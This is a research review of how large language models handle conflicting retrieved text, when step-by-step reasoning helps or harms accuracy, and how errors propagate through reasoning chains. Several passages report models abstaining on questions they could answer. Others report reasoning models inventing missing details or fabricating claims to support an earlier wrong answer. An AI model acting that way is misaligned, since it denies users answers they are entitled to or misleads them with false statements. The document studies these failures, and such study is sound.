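Adding the correct text nearly eliminated the errors caused by true statements about something else, since those statements don't contradict it. False statements still misled the models, mostly when they came first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) also reports that models often detect a conflict internally but give too much weight to the earlier evidence. Wang and colleagues put the texts after the question, so the effect could come from the first text's position or from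 its closeness to the question. A system that orders passages by search score therefore risks giving a false passage extra influence, because the score measures relevance rather than truth.

Some models abstain when sources disagree. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction, while many other models relied on a single source. But Claude also abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

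An outdated document was often correct when it was written. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that retrieving the current version alongside it would prevent most errors, as long as both are dated. If an old page gives a figure without a date, the model cannot identify it as outdated, and the page may mislead as much as a false one.

Even with clear dates and places, the six models identified only 62.4% of the mismatched statements as inapplicable when asked directly whether each one applied to the question. When only mismatched text was supplied, telling the models to use only applicable text and otherwise abstain cut errors from 29.3% to 15.1%, but it also cut correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models mostly abstained. When only the correct text was supplied, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%.

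*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least persuasive for facts that change over time or are in dispute. A model may therefore rely on outdated knowledge for some of the questions where it most needs new documents.

Anyone who can add text to a collection can plant false passages, and careful wording can make them as hard to detect as honest mistakes.

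## Deciding whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning

Like retrieval, step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. It usually raises accuracy on mathematics and formal logic, changes it little on many other tasks, and lowers it on a few. With current models, the decision is often which model or setting to use, because reasoning models write a chain of thought without being prompted to.

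### Where reasoning helps most

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared CoT with direct answering. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. In the remaining categories, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it.

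Their own tests of 14 models on 20 question sets showed the same pattern. CoT raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 41.6 points on a harder mathematics set. It made little or no difference on most questions about everyday knowledge or the meaning of a text, such as where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup.

Sprague and colleagues also checked 182 combinations of model and question set outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and CoT brought a statistically significant gain in 59. Of those 59, 26 came from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects, including mathematics. Up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The sign is a rough marker of calculation, but a system can't rely on it to decide in advance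 whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning, because it may appear only after the model has started reasoning.

One study tested why chain-of-thought prompting helps with calculation by separating planning a solution from carrying it out. The model first wrote a plan, such as a Python program for a word problem. Then the model answered immediately, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program. On many of the question sets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan. The interpreter was usually more accurate still, so a system that can run code should usually have the model write a program for a calculation.

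These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the papers in the survey used older ones. The results are good evidence about which tasks benefit from a CoT prompt, but the size of the gains may not apply to current models.

### Patterns that are hard to put into words

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where step-by-step reasoning lowers models' performance by choosing six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. It consistently lowered performance on three of them.

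One of the three used artificial grammars. Each grammar is a small diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on every arrow, and following the arrows spells out a string. The models saw 15 strings from a grammar and had to judge whether a new one followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the other half had one letter changed. There were 4,400 questions from 100 grammars, and guessing would score 50%:

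| Model | Direct answering | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The largest gap in the paper, 36.3 points, is between two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on 440 of the questions, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on them by answering directly. The researchers couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so they used GPT-4o as the baseline. Other differences between the models could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. In a further test on 440 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 62.5% with chain-of-thought prompting.

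In one failure, GPT-4o rejected the valid string DGBDQC because it had only six letters. It wrote that all the example strings had seven, but they included DGBDC, which has five, and FDMUMR, which has six.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up such patterns statistically but can't describe them well, so the written steps lead it to a worse rule. They tested this indirectly by telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a useful clue in these grammars. Its accuracy with CoT rose only to 68.4%, so the hint didn't remove most of the loss. The loss also persisted when they varied the randomness of the model's output, and on slightly simpler grammars. It disappeared only on the simplest ones, where GPT-4o was always right with or without CoT.

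Another task was to pick out the same person from five computer-generated faces that all fit one description, such as a young woman with short brown hair. CoT lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8% to 94.8%. All six models did worse, though one model's drop was not significant, and two scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

CoT clearly hurt these models on faces, but the reason is uncertain. The proposed explanation is that words can't capture the small differences between faces. If that were the main cause, CoT should have hurt less in a follow-up test where the faces had different descriptions, which should have made them easier to tell apart in words. But GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 61% to 32% with CoT.

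### Rules with exceptions, and hidden rules

In Liu and colleagues' third task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes. They received the right answer after each guess and repeated the list until they got every vehicle right or had gone through it 15 times. One feature, such as being built for a cold climate, predicted the class for 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could instead look up the earlier answer for that plate.

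GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds when answering directly and 12.5 with CoT, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.3 and 6.4. With CoT, GPT-4o kept classifying about eight of the ten vehicles correctly, the number that fitted the general rule, even though its prompt contained the right answers for the other two.

Liu and colleagues argue that CoT pushed the model towards general rules. Two results support this. CoT did better than direct answering in the first round, when the model had no earlier answers to look up. CoT also did as well as direct answering when a strongly worded prompt told the model to match licence plates. This tests the mechanism more directly than the tests for grammars and faces.

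The three remaining tasks show that difficulty for people is only a rough guide to how CoT affects models. CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences. It mostly helped the stronger models choose between apartments with long lists of features, and made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. People struggle with the apartment task partly because they can't remember all the features, while the models had the whole list in the prompt.

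In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could work out the rules of games based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack from short records of play. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

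This is weak evidence that reasoning caused the difference, because the two groups contained different models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is far larger than the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the reasoning group. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each stated rule was correct.

When the researchers read the failed chains, the most common mistake they found was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as treating card suits as numbers. This accounted for 40–61% of the errors, depending on the game and model. They then gave the reasoning models a template for the steps, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit on length. Accuracy rose by 20–40% on several invented rules in chess and dice. This suggests that badly chosen steps caused some of the errors, but it doesn't show that the same models would have done better without reasoning.

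### Medical text, and other explanations for a loss

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations, and the tasks included classifying diseases, extracting details and writing summaries. CoT lowered average scores for 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points and GPT-4o lost 3.5, while weaker models tended to lose more. The other 13 models gained 0.1 to 2.2 points.

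The wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain this result. The researchers wrote four other versions of each prompt for every task and repeated the test on four models. CoT still lowered the scores by similar amounts.

Formatting is harder to rule out. On extraction tasks, a model had to return each item with all its details in the right form. On question answering and summaries, the score measured how many words the response shared with a reference text. A model could therefore understand a record equally well with CoT but lose points for presenting the answer differently. One of the later analyses included only models that gave valid CoT responses more than 90% of the time, which suggests that some of the others often failed to.

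Wu and colleagues link the accuracy losses to chains that were long or that strayed from the patient's record. CoT lowered accuracy less when the chain mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text. They compared both methods on the same questions, which partly controls for difficulty. But the link is only a correlation, because they didn't change the content of the chains to see whether accuracy would improve.

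Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma-4B, a small Google model with medical training, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Accuracy was 47.6% with direct answering and 41.9% with CoT. CoT helped on 512 questions and harmed 750, a net loss of 238. (The paper's full set of counts implies accuracies of 54.1% and 48.4%, so some of its figures must be wrong, but the difference is 5.7 points either way.)

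Some of the harmful changes would matter in practice. In one case, the model recognized organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

The way the study extracted answers may have caused part of the loss. It cut off every response after 256 tokens, and its program took the first valid option it found as the answer. In one example, the model described option A, tuberculosis, as rare in children, then reached the limit while discussing option B. The program recorded A, although the model hadn't reached a conclusion. With CoT, the share of answers recorded as A rose from 45.9% to 52.3%, as one would expect if this happened often.

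Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that formatting can't explain the loss, because their program failed to find an answer in only 2.1% of CoT responses and 1.4% of direct ones. But those rates don't count responses from which the program extracted the wrong letter. A rerun with a higher limit and a clearly marked final answer would show how much of the loss remains.

They suggest that medical training had already taught the model useful patterns of reasoning, which the written steps then disrupted. They didn't test this by running the same questions on a version without medical training. Specialized training can't be the only cause of such losses, since general-purpose models also did worse in Wu and colleagues' study.

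### Images and letters

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared CoT with direct answering on 12 kinds of image task, using 14 models without built-in reasoning. CoT raised accuracy by an average of 6.1% on mathematics, 4.9% on questions about several images and 2.9% on science. It lowered accuracy by 4.8% on counting objects and by 4.6% on visual grounding (finding the part of an image that a description refers to). On logic and algorithm puzzles, CoT often helped larger models and hurt smaller ones.

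The researchers suggest that extra reasoning steps distract a model from tasks that mainly require looking at an image. They found that models paid less attention to the image, and rechecked it less often, as their reasoning went on. This fits the explanation, but they didn't test whether making a model look at the image again would remove the losses on counting and grounding.

Tasks about individual letters are difficult because a model receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters. Its input therefore doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. Writing the letters out one by one has had mixed results, even though it should help.

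Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested recent open-weight models on such tasks, including whether a string reads the same backwards. Two of the models had a setting that turned reasoning on or off. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way on the easier tasks. Qwen3.6-27B's results on the 800 palindrome questions depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained:

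| Examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, nearly all the extra errors came from the model rejecting real palindromes. Every response was in the required format, so formatting errors don't explain the loss in accuracy. Larni and colleagues suggest that the chains interfere with a task the model can already do, but they didn't test this. They also warn that the setting changes other things besides the chain, including the template around the prompt.

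Reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples, so the loss may come from combining reasoning with examples. The examples showed only answers, which may have led the model to check the strings less carefully. It would be simple to try removing the examples before turning reasoning off.

### What a CoT instruction adds to a reasoning model

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step mostly asks it to do what it would do anyway. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this instruction in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report for the Wharton School. They asked each of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to think step by step, and another told it to answer directly without any explanation or thinking.

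The step-by-step prompt raised the average accuracy of o3-mini by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3%. Responses took 20–80% (roughly 10 to 20 seconds) longer. These figures compare two instructions, and the models may have reasoned under both, since a prompt doesn't necessarily stop a reasoning model from using its built-in chain of thought.

The repeated runs also showed whether a model was right every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of questions with 25 correct answers out of 25 fell by 13.1%, a much larger drop than in its average. A model's average accuracy can even rise while this share falls. Suppose a model answering directly is always right on 40 of 100 questions and always wrong on the rest. With CoT, it is right 97% of the time on the first 40 and 30% of the time on the other 60. Its average accuracy rises from 40% to about 57%. But its chance of answering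 one of the first 40 questions correctly all 25 times is 0.97^25, or about 47%, so the number of questions it gets right every time falls from 40 to about 19.

Among the older models with no built-in reasoning, chain-of-thought prompting raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score by 13.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 11.7%. Claude also answered more questions correctly every time, but most of the other models became less consistent. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. The average matters most to someone who asks a question once, but a product that must give every customer the same correct answer also needs consistency.

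Meincke and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for neither step-by-step reasoning nor a direct answer. Many of the older models wrote out some reasoning anyway, so adding a CoT instruction improved accuracy less than the comparison with direct answering suggests. Telling a model to answer directly could itself lower accuracy by preventing that reasoning. A team that wants short responses can let the model reason and show the user only the final answer.

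All of these results come from one set of science questions and from models released by mid-2025. They give little reason to add a general CoT instruction to a reasoning model, but they don't cover more specific instructions, such as telling the model which document to check first.

### Recalling facts

Recalling a single fact doesn't seem to require intermediate steps, and chain-of-thought prompting barely helped with factual knowledge in older studies. More recent evidence suggests that reasoning can help a model recall facts it learned in training but can't produce immediately.

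Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the text just before the fact in the article, without the answer, and asking it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model, with reasoning turned off, was right more than half the time on either task.

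Next, they asked about the fact without the surrounding text. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They asked for each half of the fact with two differently worded questions, and counted the model as knowing the fact only if it was usually right on all four.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it. Across the reasoning models, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

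Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points when the facts came from little-read articles and by 11.3 points when they came from popular ones.

Of the three explanations Calderon and colleagues considered, the one that best fits the results is that reasoning helps the model recall a fact it has already stored. They inferred this from the pattern of answers and didn't observe the process inside the models. The results don't fit the explanation that reasoning makes answers more varied, so that the model occasionally hits on the right one, because the reasoning models became more consistent. It is also less likely that reasoning lets the model work out the answer from other facts, because the questions didn't require combining facts and reasoning helped much less with facts the model hadn't stored.

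The gain in consistency seems to conflict with the Wharton report by Meincke and colleagues, but the difference may come from the models and tasks. Calderon and colleagues turned built-in reasoning on and off for simple factual questions, while the largest losses of consistency in the Wharton report came from prompting older models to reason about difficult science questions.

Multiple-choice tests may also hide this benefit. In Calderon and colleagues' study, models could often recognize an answer among several options even when they couldn't produce it on their own. Many of Sprague and colleagues' question sets were multiple choice, which may be one reason CoT helped so little with knowledge.

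The study covers only well-documented facts, each with a single correct answer. Its accuracy score excludes the rare responses that didn't attempt an answer, so the study can't show whether reasoning helps a model identify questions it can't answer correctly.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognize when a question can't be answered, using 20 question sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. A response counted as an abstention if it pointed out the problem or expressed uncertainty instead of giving a definite answer.

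The researchers compared two models with versions given further training in reasoning. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training usually covers. In some reasoning chains, the model noted that information was missing but then made up the missing detail or gave a definite answer anyway.

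*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap between what happens inside a reasoning model and what it writes. The models showed internal signs of recognizing that a problem was unsolvable but often failed to abstain. Jin and colleagues found the same failure with images. When they covered essential parts, reasoning models expressed more doubt in their chains of thought but still rarely declined to answer.

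A likely cause is that reasoning training usually rewards correct answers to answerable problems, so a model gets little practice at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence for this in another family of models, whose developers had released versions from several stages of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The written steps seem to contribute too, since abstention generally fell further when the researchers let the two reasoning models write longer chains, even though accuracy on reasoning tasks rose.

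The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025. A small language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size may be quite different in current models.

These results are compatible with the gains in factual recall. Calderon and colleagues asked only questions that have answers, while abstention fell on questions that don't. With reasoning, the same model could therefore recall more facts and also give more false answers to questions it should decline. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) increased abstention, but they doubt it fixes the underlying problem.

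### The evidence by type of task

The ratings below cover both how consistent the results are and how well each study isolated the effect of reasoning.

| Task | Usual effect of reasoning | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, symbolic tasks and formal logic | Large gain, though running code is often better | Strong: 110 papers and separate tests on 14 models |
| Everyday knowledge and reading comprehension | Little change | Strong for models up to 2024, unclear for newer ones |
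| Recalling facts without answer options | Gain, especially for obscure facts | Fairly strong: the same models with reasoning on and off, but one study |
| Difficult science questions | Higher average, often less consistent | Moderate: many repeated runs, but one question set |
| Artificial grammars and faces | Loss | Moderate: consistent in most models tested, but all are old and the cause is uncertain |
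| Learning labels that have exceptions | Slower learning | Moderate: three old models, with a direct test of the cause |
| Understanding clinical text | Small loss, larger in weak models | Moderate: many models and tasks, but formatting may contribute |
| Medical exam questions with MedGemma | Loss | Weak: one small model, with responses cut short |
| Working out hidden rules | Lower accuracy in reasoning models | Weak: the study compared different models |
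| Counting objects and visual grounding | Small loss | Moderate for the effect, weak for the cause |
| Tasks about individual letters | Mixed | Weak: results depend on the model and prompt |
| Recognizing unanswerable questions | Fewer abstentions after reasoning training | Moderate: many question sets, but two pairs of models |
| Any task, when adding a CoT instruction to a reasoning model | Little change and slower responses | Limited: three models and one question set |

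## How a mistake in one step reaches the answer

Each step in a chain of thought becomes input for the next, so a single wrong step can spoil the answer. This is error propagation. How often it happens depends on how many steps the chain has, how often the model makes a mistake, and how often it builds on a mistake instead of ignoring or correcting it. (A model can also reach the right answer and then reason its way past it, which is a matter of how much reasoning to allow.)

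### The simple model

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and any wrong step ruins the answer. A chain of n steps is then right with probability:

(1 − e)^n

With a 2% error rate per step, 82% of 10-step chains, 55% of 30-step chains and 13% of 100-step chains are right. If e is the error rate per step, half of all chains fail by about 0.69/e steps, which is 34 steps at 2% and 69 at 1%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that improving per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% looks minor on a short test but doubles the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

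The formula wrongly assumes that errors are independent, so that a step is equally likely to go wrong wherever it comes in the chain and whatever happened before it. It also wrongly assumes that the model never repairs an error. If only a fraction f of errors carry through to the answer, the formula becomes roughly (1 − e × f)^n. With a 2% error rate and 30 steps, repairing half of the errors raises the success rate from 55% to 74%.

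The error rate also varies widely between models and tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked them to look up and add the numbers for a series of words. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, which in the simple model implies an error rate of about 0.01% per step. Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 at the same accuracy, and four models that had to answer without written steps could add no more than six.

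### An error rate that grows along the chain

*The Deterministic Horizon* replaces the constant error rate with one that rises at every step:

error rate at step i = ε₀ + γ × i / L

Here, ε₀ is the starting rate, γ sets how fast it rises, and L is roughly the number of steps over which the model can still make reliable use of its earlier work. The chance of m correct steps in a row is the product of (1 − error rate) over all of them. Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), that product can't exceed exp of minus the sum of the rates. The numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m + 1)/2, so:

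chance of no error in m steps ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1) / 2L)

For GPT-4o, the paper uses ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001, so the error rate rises from 2.1% at the first step to 5% at the thirtieth. The table compares this rising rate with two constant rates. The second constant rate, 3.1%, also gives a 50% chance of completing 22 steps without an error.

| Steps | Rising error rate | Constant 2% | Constant 3.1% |
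|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| 22 | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| 30 | 34% | 55% | 39% |
| 50 | 10% | 36% | 21% |

The main test was a puzzle in which the model had to put a list of 8 to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. The close match with the formula isn't independent evidence for it, because the researchers fitted its parameters to accuracy curves like this one. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles favoured a rising rate over a constant one, but in the table a well-chosen constant rate is only a few points off until the chains get very long. A limit of 8,192 tokens per response may have caused some of the failures on those very long chains.

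The most common failure was losing track of the list. In one chain, the model tried to swap the second and third items of 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. It wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 instead of 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, and its next swap started from the wrong list.

Errors also clustered. A step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one, or 2.87 times as often. This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because hard puzzles produce more errors throughout, and errors will also cluster near the end if the error rate rises along the chain.

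The formula applies only to tasks where the model must track an exact state, and long chains aren't always hard. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B" and asked whether the last item followed from the first. Most models were perfect or nearly perfect with 128 rules, whereas a 2% error rate per step would leave only 8% of chains intact.

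That result is weak evidence about written reasoning, however, because the correct answer was always "True", so a model could score 100% without following the rules. Seven of the models also scored 100% despite a limit of 128 tokens per response, which is too few to write out 128 steps. The only two models below 95% were reasoning models, which had room to write the steps.

### Changing one step on purpose

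In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how often a model builds on a wrong step. They used questions that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They did this a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chains of reasoning, producing 21,238 continuations.

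In the cafeteria problem described earlier, suppose the step 23 − 20 = 3 became 23 − 20 = 8. A model that follows the error writes 8 + 6 = 14. A model that corrects it remarks that 23 − 20 is 3 and answers 9. A model that ignores it writes 3 + 6 = 9 without comment. The table shows how often Gemma did each on GSM8K, on the academic questions of MMLU, and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

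| Questions | Followed the error | Corrected it | Ignored it | Accuracy before any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| BBH | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% | 57.9% |

The figures for errors that Gemma followed are more reliable than the split between errors it ignored and errors it corrected. A language model made that split, and rewording its instructions changed the share of recovered cases it labeled as ignored from 4% to 89%. Two people who checked 500 continuations always agreed on whether Gemma had followed the error, though their labels lowered the BBH figure because the automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample, they labeled Gemma as following the error in 24% of BBH cases, 15% of MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases, which is the same order as in the automatic scoring but with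 smaller gaps.

The harder the questions, the more often the error reached the answer. But the kind of change differed too. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu had altered a number or an arithmetic operation, while on the other two sets they had altered text, for example by confidently asserting a wrong option. They therefore ran a matched test that used both kinds of change on GSM8K and on a harder arithmetic task from BBH. The figures are the percentages of errors that Gemma followed:

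| Kind of change | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Gemma followed more errors on the harder task with either kind of change, so difficulty itself matters. The kind of change also mattered, making a difference of 46 points on the harder task. Changed numbers did much less damage on two other BBH tasks, logical expressions (18.9%) and counting objects (16.2%), so the 64.5% is an extreme case. Jia and Mu calculate that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, and the kind of change for 0.8%. Their calculation gives the harder arithmetic task its own difficulty level, so it probably counts effects of the task's other features as effects of difficulty.

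The cleanest evidence comes from within MMLU, where all 29 subjects had the same format and the same kinds of change. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% of those in global facts.

A likely reason is that a model can solve an easy problem without relying on the altered step, since the question is still in its input. On a hard problem it needs the written steps, so an error in one misleads it. Early errors also did more harm than late ones. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the chain and 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through, partly because an early error leaves more steps to build on it. The size of a numerical error made almost no difference.

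Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with two other models:

| Errors followed | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Llama and the DeepSeek model were both less accurate than Gemma on all three sets. Llama also followed more errors than Gemma, but the DeepSeek model, which had been trained in reasoning, followed far fewer than Gemma on MMLU and BBH. Reasoning training may make a model better at recovering from errors. But the changed steps came after the model's main block of reasoning, when a reasoning model has normally settled on an answer. An error inside that block could be harder to recover from.

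These percentages don't measure how often chains go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers inserted every error into a chain that had already led to the right answer. A model's own mistakes tend to come where its knowledge or skill is weak, so it may be less likely to notice them. The failure rate also depends on how often errors occur. If a model made an error in 2% of steps, 98% of 30-step chains would be right if it followed errors at the GSM8K rate, and 68% would be right at the rate for harder arithmetic. The experiment more closely matches cases where wrong steps come from outside the model, such as a faulty tool result.

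### Where a model's own errors begin

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the first error in reasoning chains that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote for competition mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro judged each step, and people checked its judgments. More than 85% of the first errors came in the first 30% of the chain, and 43.5% of the failed chains contained only one invalid step.

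This is far earlier than the formulas predict. In a 30-step chain with the rising error rate from *The Deterministic Horizon*, only about 31% of first errors would come in the first nine steps. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The swaps in a list puzzle are all much alike, but in a competition problem the model has to interpret the question and choose a method near the start.

The study measured an error's position as a fraction of the chain's length, which also makes errors look earlier than they were. Failed chains ran much longer than successful ones, mostly because the model kept going after the error. An error at step 10 is halfway through a 20-step chain, but if it causes the model to write another 30 steps, it falls only a fifth of the way through.

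### How one error leads to another

When one step is wrong, later steps inherit its result, so they give a wrong answer even if the model carries them out perfectly. The error may also make new mistakes more likely.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separated these effects in chains of tool calls. At each step, the model had to choose the next tool according to whether the last result was odd or even, and pass that result on. In six-step chains, Llama 3.1 8B got 57.2% of steps right when the researchers kept the earlier steps correct, but only 17.9% when it worked from its own earlier steps, a relative drop of 69%. A second small model's accuracy fell by 68%. The strongest model made no errors in 298 steps, so it showed no drop.

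Most of that loss came from earlier errors, because the scoring compared every step with the one correct chain. The tools used hidden constants, so a model that had a wrong number had practically no chance of getting back to the right one. It got no credit for any later step, even if it handled that step correctly. The researchers then rescored the same responses by whether each step was right for the number the model had. After an error, the two small models were 15% and 32% less likely to get a step right. Errors therefore seemed to lead to new mistakes, but the estimates are very uncertain, and the second model was mostly choosing the opposite of what the rule required.

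*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) shows models making new false claims in support of an earlier wrong answer. The study asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, and the models nearly always answered before explaining. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 isn't prime, then supported this by writing that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no. In separate conversations, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The correct answer was always no, so a general tendency to answer no could have raised both figures.

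Asking for the steps first removed most of the errors. Both models then answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model could identify as false when shown the claim by itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to continue its text consistently, even when the text contains a mistake.

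Sinha and colleagues tested whether a history of mistakes has the same effect. They had models keep a running total over many turns, adding one number per turn without written reasoning. Qwen3 32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

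With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate. But as the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Because they controlled the history, the experiment is much better evidence of causation than the 2.87 ratio.

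Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task over producing the most likely continuation of the text. Another is that the system removes a reasoning model's earlier chains of thought from its input, so the model works out each turn afresh. The task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter still worked where the running total had failed, probably because each step only added 1.

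### What repairs a chain

The most effective fix is to give exact work to a program, which doesn't make the model's mistakes. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, twelve models solved 17–42% of the puzzles needing more than 20 swaps by written reasoning, and 76–94% when they could call a solver. The solver found the whole sequence of swaps and the models only had to pass on the puzzle and copy out the solution, so this improvement is the most that such a tool could add. The remaining failures came from mistakes in formatting and copying.

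Training on correct chains helped much less. After training on 5,000 of them, Llama 3.1 8B improved by 6.2 points on puzzles that needed up to 10 swaps, but by only 0.9 points on those that needed more than 20.

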